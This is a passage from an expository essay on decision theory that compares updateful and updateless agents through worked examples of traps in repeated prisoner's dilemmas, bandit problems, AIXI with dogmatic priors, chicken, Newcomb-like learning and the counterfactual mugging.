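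The assumption about the best pair is demanding. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent must also be able to reason about its own expectations, which is hard to formalize without contradiction. The paper describes the limits on rewriting as severe and predicts that future theorems could relax but not eliminate them.

A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay had already raised a case that tests the second assumption. The case involves an updateless agent that treats correlations between its decision and other facts as reasons. The agent's decisions today and tomorrow are different events, so they may be correlated with different facts.

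Suppose an agent will play a prisoner's dilemma tomorrow against someone whose choice is correlated with the agent's decision tomorrow but not with anything it does today. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Tomorrow, the agent may cooperate because its cooperation makes the other player more likely to cooperate. Today, it assigns a fixed probability p to the other player cooperating, so rewriting itself to defect is worth 1 + 2p and rewriting itself to cooperate is worth 2p. Because defecting is worth 1 more, the agent rewrites itself to defect and doesn't trust its later self to make the decision.

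Demski replied that the question is always under what assumptions an agent would choose not to modify itself. To exclude this case, he would assume that rewriting a later action has the same correlations as taking that action later. He thought UDT needed such an assumption anyway, because the environment should respond to the policy an agent carries out, not to how the agent arrived at it.

The commenter agreed that this assumption would deal with the counterexample but doubted that it holds in practice. A person's decision about how to program an early AI is probably correlated mostly with the decisions of other humans. If that AI became a superintelligence and faced the same choice a thousand years later, its decision would probably be correlated mostly with those of other superintelligences. Demski answered that he would count it as a success if, without the assumption, a UDT agent stopped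 endorsing UDT but still chose a sensible successor. He also thought it quite plausible that UDT would have to be generalized.

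## Traps that catch both kinds of agent

The agreement proof showed that an updateful agent that plans ahead makes the same moves as an updateless agent with the same prior, provided that the other players respond only to the agent's actual moves. The proof covered games that are sure to end, but the result also holds for endless games in which players discount later rounds, because distant rounds count for almost nothing. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that in such games choosing the best continuation after one history never conflicts with choosing the best one after another. Ties aside, any trap in these games that catches one agent also catches the other, in the same round and with the same probability.

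The two agents can make the same moves even if they start thinking at different times. An updateless agent might take its prior from long before the game, while the Bayesian arrives with beliefs formed by experience. Their moves still match if the Bayesian got those beliefs by conditioning the same early prior and the updateless agent remembers the same experience, because the updateless policy specifies a move for that experience. Leong said only that he didn't find it obvious that either agent is worse, but in these games neither agent is worse.

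### An opponent who may or may not punish

Suppose an agent plays an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

The opponent is either a pushover, who always cooperates, or a punisher, who cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. The agent assigns prior probability p to the punisher. Both types cooperate as long as the agent does, so the agent's observations are equally likely under either hypothesis and its probability for the punisher stays at p. The agent can learn which type it faces only by defecting.

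Cooperating forever is worth 30 against either opponent. Defecting forever is worth 50 against the pushover but 5 + 9 = 14 against the punisher, because it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

| Plan | Against the pushover | Against the punisher | Expected value if p = 0.5 | Expected value if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate forever | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect forever | 50 | 14 | 32 | 28.4 |

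The expected value of defecting immediately is 50 − 36p, which is more than the 30 from always cooperating when p is below 5/9. Cooperating for k rounds and then defecting is worth 30 + 0.9ᵏ × (20 − 36p), so both kinds of agent should defect immediately or never.

When p is 0.5, the agent defects. Half the time it meets the punisher and spends every later round in mutual defection, scoring a total of 14 instead of 30. It then knows what kind of opponent it has, but can't use that knowledge to restore cooperation.

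If the agent gives the punisher a probability p of 0.6, it never defects, so it never learns which type of opponent it faces, and p is still 0.6 after a million rounds. If the opponent is a pushover, the agent forgoes 20 units of discounted payoff.

Both agents chose reasonably given their priors. If an agent knew the opponent's type before the game, it would expect 40 with p at 0.5 and 38 with p at 0.6, so the information would be worth 8 in both cases. Good's theorem doesn't help because it applies only to free information, and the agent can learn the opponent's type only by risking permanent punishment.

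A more patient agent experiments less here, even though it has longer to benefit from what it learns, because it also cares more about being punished forever. With a discount factor of d, the agent defects when p, the probability it assigns to facing the punisher, is below 1/(2d). This threshold falls from 5/9 at d = 0.9 towards 1/2 as d approaches 1. An agent with d at 0.5 or less defects even if it is almost certain that it faces the punisher.

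### Beliefs that play never tests

An agent can also stop learning even when no single action does lasting damage. Suppose a gambler can play either of two slot machines each round, with the same discount factor of 0.9. One always pays 50 cents. The other pays $1 or nothing. It is equally likely to be a good machine that pays 80% of the time or a bad one that pays 20% of the time.

Each win or loss shifts the gambler's odds by a factor of four, as the inspector's test results did. At first, both machines have an expected payoff of 50 cents, but the gambler can also learn from playing the unknown one, so he tries it. The best policy is to play it until losses outnumber wins by two, when the probability that it is good has fallen to 1/17, and then switch to the known machine. He learns nothing about the unknown machine by playing the known one, so he never has a reason to switch back.

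A good machine eventually produces two more losses than wins with probability (0.2 / 0.8)² = 1/16, and the gambler then permanently gives up a machine worth 80 cents a round for one worth 50. An updateless gambler gives up at the same moment, because its policy is to switch after any record with two more losses than wins.

Economists have studied this effect since 1974, when Michael Rothschild analyzed a shop that must learn which of two prices is more profitable. He showed that even a shop that experiments optimally may settle permanently on the less profitable one.

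In games, the untested beliefs concern what other players would do. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term self-confirming equilibrium for a situation in which every player acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, a player may cooperate because it fears punishment from an opponent who would not punish defection.

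Such a mistake isn't always bad for the players as a group. If two players each overestimate the other's willingness to punish, they may cooperate forever and each collect 30, although each could have exploited the other.

### A prior that makes every deviation look fatal

The gambler tried the unknown machine, but with some priors an agent never experiments at all. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI, Hutter's idealized Bayesian agent, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). AIXI gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, then chooses the actions that maximize its expected discounted reward.

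Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, the "dogma", however poor it is. They construct an environment that behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect as long as the agent follows the dogma. If the agent departs from it, the environment gives zero reward forever, which they call hell. They then mix this environment with AIXI's ordinary prior. The new prior still gives every computable environment positive probability, so it doesn't exclude the true one.

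Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its rewards. Suppose the mixture gives hell-for-deviators a probability of 10/11 and the ordinary prior 1/11. Departing from the dogma then has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would earn the maximum reward under the ordinary prior. The agent therefore follows the dogma if its value under the ordinary prior is more than 0.1. Observations don't change the two weights while the agent obeys, because both parts of the mixture make the same predictions. The agent departs only if the dogma's expected value becomes very low.

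AIXI with a dogmatic prior can do worse than random guessing. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, random guessing earns an average of 1/2 per bit, but AIXI will stick to a dogma that gets only every third bit right and earns 1/3. It can get stuck in the same way on any slot machine, or in any repeating loop of actions, that gives enough reward to keep the threat effective. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this trap, because threats of later punishment don't deter it.

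*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that don't contain the agent's overall mixture. It pairs each environment with a much more probable copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the dogma but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. An updateless agent with this prior would follow the dogma too, because the dogma also has the highest expected utility before any observation.

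One objection is that such priors are unreasonable. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but add that researchers have no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments that short programs can describe, but program length depends on the programming language. Requiring a language that translates easily into a standard one raises the same problem, because the standard must also be chosen.

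### Learning to predict an opponent

In the punisher example, the agent had the right two hypotheses about its opponent. If the opponent is instead another agent that thinks the same way, with p at 0.5 for both, each expects the other to be either a pushover or a punisher, and each defects in the first round. But neither a pushover nor a punisher defects first, so both players see a move they gave probability zero. Neither procedure specifies what a player should do after that.

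*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players in an infinitely repeated game with discounting. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, and plays a best response to its beliefs about the others. If those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually learn to predict the future course of play accurately. Their play also comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

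This theorem doesn't rule out every trap, because it concerns only the course of play. Cooperating forever with a pushover isn't a best response, but it produces the same moves as the equilibrium between two punishers. The theorem also doesn't specify which equilibrium the players reach. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes players who consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever their priors over these strategies, two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever after some point. For example, a player who is sure that the other will start defecting in round 50 starts defecting in round 49.

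In that example, each player's best response is always among the strategies the other considers possible. Leike and colleagues point out that if those strategies also include tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, a best response may fall outside the set. Enlarging the set creates more complicated best responses, which a player must also consider, and so on.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 how hard it is to find a large enough set. His result applies to games such as matching pennies, in which two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players choose deterministically and each learns to predict the other, each could win every round, which is impossible. So at least one isn't playing a best response. They could avoid this by randomizing, but a player that maximizes expected utility will randomize only if both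 sides have exactly the same value.

As Wyeth and colleagues summarize the general result, no set of strategies can have all four of these properties in such games:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The set always contains a nearly best response for each player.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the set.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomizing strategy would take with at least some fixed probability.

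Foster and Young's *Impossibility of predicting* (2001) describes simple games in which players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. The payoffs in these games include small random changes, so the chance that two actions have exactly equal value is zero. Rational players therefore don't randomize, and the problem with matching pennies arises again.

Leike and colleagues got around Nachbar's result by giving all the players access to a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers whether a given program will produce a given output with a probability above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Some programs would make any fixed answer wrong, such as one that queries the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produces the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability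 is exactly at the threshold. For this program, it gives each answer half the time, so the program produces each output half the time.

With a reflective oracle, players can reason about each other without simulating each other in an endless loop. The set of strategies that programs can carry out with the oracle's help includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Some strategies in the set randomize in a way that no deterministic member can imitate, so the set lacks the last property on the list and Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to it.

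Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper did not correctly formulate or fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their extension supplies a solution by constructing a mixed strategy that gives some weight to every strategy in the set and still belongs to the set. Each player uses this mixed strategy as its belief about the others. If the players know which repeated game they are in, they converge in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. An updateless player with the same prior makes the same moves, so it converges too.

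No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate a suitable one with answers that eventually settle, but it can't determine at any point how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### When the players must also learn the game

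Kalai and Lehrer's players know their payoffs. If players also have to learn the rules, a grain of truth is no longer enough, as Leike and colleagues show with matching pennies. In their example, the player who wins on a match repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first player therefore wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, though either could win every round by adjusting to the other. But neither ever changes its pattern if each has a prior under which doing so probably leads to hell, a state with the lowest payoff forever.

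They propose Thompson sampling as a remedy. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. It therefore tries actions that a player maximizing expected utility would avoid. They prove that if all players do this in any computable game, even one the players don't know at first, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on learning among several agents, also recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to address AIXI's problem with bad priors.

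This exploration can do lasting harm when the opponent may be either the pushover or the punisher. If p is 0.6, an agent using Thompson sampling has a 40% chance of treating the opponent as a pushover each time it samples. Cooperation doesn't change its beliefs, so it is certain to defect eventually. It then learns that it can collect 5 a round if the opponent is a pushover, but ends up in permanent mutual defection if the opponent is the punisher.

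Under the agent's prior, the expected loss from this is at most 1.6 units compared with cooperating forever. But an agent that faces the punisher loses up to 16. Once it is being punished, defecting is its best response, so it still meets the convergence theorem's standard for success. Leike and Hutter make a similar criticism of a related standard, under which an agent can come to act optimally by entering a trap where little is left to gain or lose.

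Neither an updateful nor an updateless agent, as defined here, would use Thompson sampling in this game, because both can expect a higher payoff by cooperating. Either could use an exploratory policy, but only if its prior favored that policy.

### Why learning theorists assume traps away

In some environments, no learner can guarantee a good result. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to 0, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever door the agent picks, there is a possible world in which it gets nothing, and it learns which world it is in only after choosing. An agent that randomizes can guarantee at most half the reward on average. These limits apply both to agents that condition and to agents that choose policies updatelessly.

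Theorists therefore often assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes when they want to prove that it will eventually do well, whatever its prior. Leike and Hutter cite a result for ergodic environments, where an agent can always return to situations it has left. The Bayesian policy eventually becomes optimal in these environments if the agent also looks further and further ahead as it gets older. This result assumes that the agent knows it is in such an environment, so its prior excludes hell.

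We can make the prisoner's dilemma recoverable by replacing the punisher with an opponent who plays tit-for-tat. The agent can now defect once, cooperate in the next round, and see whether the opponent retaliates. Against tit-for-tat, the agent gets 5 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, for a total of 5 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, slightly less than the 30 it would get by always cooperating. Against a pushover, it gets 5 and then 3, and can defect from then on, for a total of 48.2.

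With a discount factor of 0.9, the test is worthwhile unless the agent's prior for tit-for-tat is above about 0.96, compared with a limit of 5/9 for the punisher. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 raises the limit for tit-for-tat to about 0.995 but lowers the limit for the punisher to about 0.505. An agent that is nearly certain of tit-for-tat may still never test its belief, but the range of priors that trap it shrinks towards zero as it becomes more patient.

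## Traps that catch the agent that conditions

The punisher and the tit-for-tat player respond only to moves the agent has made, but many opponents also respond to what they expect the agent to do. An updateful agent takes whichever action is best given what it has seen, so an opponent who controls the agent's observations can often control its actions.

### Yielding to a commitment

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare to keep going. Each cell of the table lists the agent's payoff first.

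| | Opponent swerves | Opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Agent dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the opponent moves first and the agent sees the move. If the opponent dares, the agent gets 1 by swerving and 0 by daring, so an updateful agent swerves. If the opponent swerves, the agent dares and gets 5. An opponent who knows this expects 5 from daring and 1 from swerving, so it dares. The agent gets only 1, even though it made the best response to the opponent's move.

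An opponent who doesn't move first can get the same result with a visible commitment. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) discusses agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them cowards, because they give in to credible threats, and bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in. When two of them play chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Updateful agents fit this description unless they value refusing for its own sake, like the proud agent Schwarz imagined.

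Alice escaped because her policy of daring no matter what she saw made the predictor swerve. That policy doesn't work against every opponent. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* observes that an agent that refuses to yield to a committed opponent is itself committed, so two such agents will crash if they play each other.

### When knowing more pays less

The updateful driver might do better if it couldn't see the opponent's move. If neither driver can see the other's move, chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each dares with probability 2/3, which makes swerving worth 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/3 and daring worth 1/3 × 5 = 5/3. The agent gets 1, 5/3 or 5, depending on the equilibrium. If it moves second and the opponent knows it can see, it gets 1. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Olbrich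 and Jost, 2014) cites the harm a second mover suffers from seeing the first move as an example of information with negative value.

Seeing the opponent's move hurts the agent because the opponent knows the agent can see it. Suppose the drivers are in the third equilibrium and the agent secretly sees the opponent's move. It swerves if the opponent dares and dares if the opponent swerves, for an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 5 = 7/3. That is 2/3 more than it averages without seeing the move. If the opponent knows the agent can see, the agent gets 2/3 less than it averages without seeing.

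Good's theorem requires that the agent's ability to see leave the probabilities of the possible worlds unchanged. This holds when the agent sees in secret, but when the opponent knows the agent can see, the probability of a dare rises from 2/3 to 1, and the theorem no longer applies. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls the required assumption act-state independence and notes that it is the first to fail in game theory, where players have to consider how others will respond to them.

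Information can also hurt a player when it is unrelated to the other player's move. Wheeler gives an example by Martin Osborne, in which Ann and Bob choose at the same time. Bob can choose a safe option, which gives him 2, or one of two gambles. One gamble gives him 3 and the other gives him nothing, and each is equally likely to be the winner. Ann can be bold, which gets her 2 if Bob plays safe and nothing if he gambles, or cautious, which always gets her 1. If she is cautious, all Bob's payoffs shrink, say to a tenth.

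If Bob doesn't know which gamble wins, each is worth 1.5 on average, so he plays safe. Ann can work this out, so she is bold, and both get 2. If Bob knows which gamble wins, he takes it. Ann knows that he knows, so she is cautious, and Bob gets 0.3. He would therefore turn down the information even if it were free. If Ann could rely on him to play safe anyway, he could learn the answer without losing anything. But an updateful Bob has no reason to play safe once he knows which gamble wins.

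Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. An updateful agent that looks will take both boxes, as it does when the boxes are transparent, so it gets only $1,000 if the predictor is reliable. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the prediction should decline to look, because without looking it takes only the closed box and probably gets $1 million.

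### Counting back from the last round

Expectations about the agent can also ruin cooperation in a repeated game. Suppose two updateful players both know they will play exactly ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. They add up their payoffs without discounting.

In round ten, a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. The other player has no later round in which to punish defection, so both defect, whatever happened before. In round nine, both know that nothing they do will change round ten, and defecting again gains 1 or 2, so both defect. The same argument applies to round eight and every earlier round. They defect throughout and get 10 each, when cooperation would have given them 30 each.

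The argument holds only if each player is sure that the other will reason this way, is sure that the other is sure, and so on back through the rounds. Each player's first move then depends on what it expects the other to do in round ten, so the agent loses cooperation at the start because it is ready to defect at the end.

An agent with a different policy could do better against an updateful opponent who can foresee that policy. Suppose the agent will cooperate in all ten rounds unless the opponent defects, and then defect in every round after that. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for a total of 32. The agent gets 27, with nothing from the last round. An updateful agent can't get the opponent to expect this policy, because both know it would defect in round ten.

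The same reasoning leads to an odd prediction in the chain-store game, which Wolitzky (2024) uses to introduce *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. A chain store faces possible competitors one at a time. If a competitor enters, the store can fight, which hurts both, or accommodate. Fighting the last competitor would be pointless, and working backward from there, the theory predicts that every competitor enters and the store always accommodates. Wolitzky asks what competitor 101 should do if the store has fought the first 100. The theory has by then been wrong a hundred times, and a competitor who was certain of it gave this history a probability of zero.

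Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts proposed a solution in 1982. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the store always fights, an ordinary store can gain by imitating one that does. Competitors then stay out until the last few periods, and the number of those periods doesn't grow with the length of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a small chance that each player is committed to tit-for-tat likewise leads both to cooperate until near the end.

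The trap therefore depends on the players being certain about each other, but not every doubt removes it. Wolitzky points out that a small chance that the store always accommodates would change nothing.

### Learning from the results of play

Worley was originally concerned about agents that revise how they decide after seeing how their games turn out. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple learner in environments where this can go wrong. The learner estimates the value of each action in each situation, adjusts the estimates as rewards come in, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Standard theory assumes that rewards depend on the action taken, but in these environments they can also depend on the learner's policy, including the probabilities with which it randomizes.

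One example resembles the game of chicken. Suppose a self-driving car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which style it is using that day. Careful driving may do better because it prevents accidents. But once many cars drive carefully and people know it, other drivers may cut in front of them. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of having a policy of careful driving.

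In their version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the learner takes only the closed box with probability p. The predictor knows p and puts 10 in the closed box with that probability. The open box always holds 5. Taking only the closed box is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. Whatever its current policy, the learner finds that taking both pays 5 more, so it does that more often. But its average reward is

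p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which falls as p falls. The learner follows its own results from a possible average of 10 down to 5.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. In this Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if its reward estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on and it comes to choose only the actions with the highest estimates. At least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy.

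Some ratifiable policies are worse than others. Bell and colleagues describe a game like the one with the $100 and $200 buttons, in which always choosing the worse option is ratifiable.

The learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to one of two cities to meet it. The agent gets 10 if it chooses the other city and 0 if it meets Death. Choosing each city with probability one half is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average payoff of 5. Learners that take the action with the highest estimated payoff, except for occasional random trials, can't settle on this policy because they never choose the two cities with equal probability.

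Other learners can mix between actions. They choose actions with higher estimated values more often and gradually reduce the randomness. In simulations of an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, they reliably found the best policy if the randomness faded slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which such learners almost surely never settle, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close. The researchers suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, when losing is ten times as bad as winning is good. Simulations support this, but the researchers have no proof.

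These results support Worley's concern about learning from the outcomes of play, but they don't show that Bayesian agents would fail in the same way, because these learners don't condition on evidence about a set of possible worlds. The main trouble seems to be that they assign values to single actions. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier work, learners that assign values to whole policies usually end up with the best policy they consider. In the Newcomb example, such a learner could try each policy for a while and find that one averages 10 and the other 5.

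Exploration, which helped agents with bad priors escape, can make matters worse here. A learner that keeps trying both actions will discover that taking both boxes pays more, but if it stops exploring early, it may settle on taking only the closed box.

Later work has found ways for agents to choose the better policy, but not yet a general way to learn it. Cooper and colleagues' 2024 method, described earlier, can make taking only the closed box ratifiable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares whole policies by their worst expected result across a set of hypotheses. With $1 in the open box and $10 at stake in the closed one, the agent takes only the closed box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. This is the best policy, but the agent knew the payoffs and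 the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

### What punishment and reputation can repair

Repeating a game often gives updateful agents enough reason to do what they would have committed to. Return to the prisoner's dilemma, but with no known last round, and let each round count d times as much as the one before. Suppose both players use the punisher's strategy. Continued cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − d). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d / (1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

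3 ≥ 5 × (1 − d) + d,

so d must be at least 0.5. The discount factor can also represent the chance that there will be another round, so two players who care equally about every round can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least one half.

Neither player has to commit to the punishment, because defecting is the best response to a player who will defect forever. An updateful agent will therefore carry out the threat. But the same fact makes permanent defection an equilibrium from the start, at any discount factor, so although repetition makes cooperation possible, the players may never reach it.

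Reputation can give a more definite result when a player faces a new opponent in each round. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) assume that the opponents give some positive probability to the player being a type that always takes the action it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, its average payoff in any equilibrium is at least close to what that commitment would have earned.

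In chicken, the best commitment is to dare. Suppose both drivers move at the same time, each opponent plays once and knows all the earlier moves, and the opponents start with a probability of 0.01 that the agent always dares. An opponent will swerve if they think the probability of a dare is above 2/3. If they think it is 2/3 or less and the agent dares, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that the agent always dares by at least 1.5. Twelve such increases would take that probability above 1, so an agent that always dares can meet at most eleven opponents who don't swerve.

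An agent that dares every time therefore crashes in at most eleven rounds and gets 5 in all the others. Even if all the crashes come first, its discounted average payoff per round is 5 × d¹¹, where d is the per-round discount factor. That is about 4.5 when d is 0.99 and about 1.6 when d is 0.9. Here the opponents yield because of what they have seen, so the agent only has to convince them that it will dare, not that it is committed to daring.

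Reputation works less well when the opponent also stays for the whole game. Wolitzky explains that such an opponent may suspect the agent of planning to change its behaviour as soon as the opponent gives way, and no number of repeated dares can rule this out. Even two equally patient players who want the same thing can fail to coordinate. In one game, both get 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Each might be committed to B, but if that is unlikely enough and the players are patient enough, some equilibria still give both almost nothing.

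A reputation also takes time to build, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a player's actions may end the game first. For example, a real driver is unlikely to survive eleven crashes.

### A mugger who keeps records

Repetition can even make an updateful agent pay in a version of the counterfactual mugging. Suppose the mugger tosses a fair coin independently in each round. On heads, the mugger asks for $100. On tails, the mugger gives the agent $1,000 if it paid the last time the coin landed heads, so the mugger no longer has to predict anything.

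When the coin lands heads, the agent's choice affects its income only until the next heads, which replaces the record. If it pays, it will receive $1,000 in the next round with probability 1/2, in the round after that with probability 1/4, and so on. With a discount factor of d, these payments are worth

$1,000 × [d/2 + (d/2)² + (d/2)³ + …] = $1,000 × d / (2 − d).

Paying is better if this is more than $100, which requires 10d > 2 − d, or a discount factor d above 2/11 (about 0.18). At d = 0.9, giving up $100 brings in future payments worth about $818.

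An updateless agent has the same threshold, because this mugger responds only to actual moves and the agreement proof applies. Since the mugger keeps records, paying is an ordinary investment, and the updateless agent also refuses to make it if d is below 2/11.

When there are no later rounds, the updateful agent goes back to refusing. Even when there are, their value may not outweigh the immediate stakes. Kokotajlo notes that the fear of more bullying normally stops an agent from handing its lunch money to a schoolyard bully, but may not when the stakes are high. Suppose a bully demands $5 a day and, if the agent refuses, will carry out the threat once and then give up. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying every day has a total discounted cost of $50. An updateful agent refuses if the threatened harm is worth less than $50 and pays if it is worth more.

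Reputation also requires other people to see the relevant choice. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when players move in turn, because other players may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. For example, if no driver ever picks up the hitchhiker, none can find out whether she would have paid. She may be willing to pay every time for the sake of future rides, but she never gets the chance to build a record of paying.

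Some predictors don't use the record. Suppose the mugger goes back to working out each round what the agent would do if that round's coin landed heads. Paying now doesn't affect any later prediction, so an updateful agent that counts only what its payment would cause refuses every time and gets nothing. An agent that always pays averages $450 a round. After a thousand rounds, the updateful agent may know how much its refusals have cost it, but when the coin next lands heads, it will still calculate from its posterior that paying would lose $100.

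## Traps that catch the updateless agent

An agent that always pays the predicting mugger comes out well ahead if the mugger tosses the coin again in every round. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a version in which the mugger tosses it only once.

### One toss for every week

If the coin lands heads, this mugger comes back every week, forever, and asks for $100. If it lands tails, the mugger works out what the agent would have done after heads and gives it $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid. By the prior, paying in any one week is worth

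0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Demski discounts later weeks so that the total stays finite, and assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent however much money it has. Paying forever is then the best policy, because each week the agent leaves out of its plan, for example by stopping after a year, costs it an expected $4,950 before discounting. An agent that minds each loss more as its savings shrink might plan to stop at some point, but it would choose that point before the first visit.

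Suppose the coin lands heads. After 100 weeks the updateless agent has lost $10,000, and in week 101 it pays again. It knows how the coin landed, but it chooses by the prior, where heads still has a probability of 0.5, so nothing that happens in those 100 weeks can affect the calculation.

A mugger who tosses a new coin each week offers the same expected winnings, but the agent's actual fortunes are very different.

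| If the agent always pays | One toss for every week | A new toss each week |
|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings per week | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Actual average over many weeks | −$100 or $10,000 | Approaches $4,950 |
| Chance of being behind after 100 weeks | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ |

If the coin is tossed again each week, one tails covers the losses from 99 heads and leaves $100, so the agent is behind after 100 weeks only if every toss landed heads. Even someone who cares only about what actually happens therefore has a reason to pay. If a single toss decides every week, half of the agents that pay never get anything back.

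An agent in the heads branch is in a trap as defined so far, since it could save $100 every week but its own rule prevents it, though the agent agreed to be there. A commenter on Demski's essay thought the case no different from a mugger who comes once and asks for a recurring payment, and another asked why repetition should matter when the agent learns nothing relevant between visits. Wei Dai wrote that UDT's behavior here seemed fine to him. Demski later accepted that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition, which seems right. The argument for paying is the same in week 100 as in week 1, so anyone who objects to the hundredth payment should explain how the first was different.

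For readers willing to keep paying, Demski replaces the coin with a digit in the binary expansion of π, and the mugger uses the same digit every week. If the agent's prior gives each value a probability of 0.5, the figures don't change. But unlike the coin toss, the digit could not have come out differently, and the agent may be able to calculate it. To keep paying after calculating it, the agent must give half its weight to a world in which arithmetic comes out differently. One reader would pay every week on a coin toss but leaned towards never paying on a digit, because a world with a different digit would probably conflict with other things the reader had observed.

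The agent's answer also depends on when it fixed its prior. An agent that worked out the digit just before fixing its prior is almost certain from the start that the digit has the losing value, so it refuses every week. An agent that worked it out just afterwards pays forever, even though both agents know the same things by the time the mugger arrives.

### Lizard World

Demski also makes a more general argument about where the prior comes from. When we say that UDT pays in the mugging, we usually assume a prior that matches the problem as stated. A real agent would have had to learn from experience that it faces such a mugger. Its prior would also have to contain nothing else that affects what it should do when the mugger asks, which Demski finds implausible.

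His example is an agent whose prior gives a probability of 0.5 to living on Earth and 0.5 to living in Lizard World. The lizards there admire updateful behaviour and richly reward any agent whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do. (They make an exception for how the agent responds to their own offer, because adjusting one's conduct on Earth to earn a reward somewhere else is itself an updateless thing to do.)

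Let w_E and w_L be the prior probabilities of Earth and Lizard World. Let G be the expected gain, on Earth, from a policy of paying in the mugging, and let R be the lizards' reward for a policy of refusing. A policy of paying then contributes w_E × G to the total and a policy of refusing contributes w_L × R, so the updateless agent refuses whenever

w_L × R > w_E × G.

With a $10,000 prize and a single visit, G is $4,950. If the two worlds are equally probable, any reward above $4,950 makes the agent refuse. If Lizard World has probability 0.01, the reward must exceed $490,050. Seeing that it is on Earth doesn't change the agent's choice, because neither side of the inequality contains a posterior.

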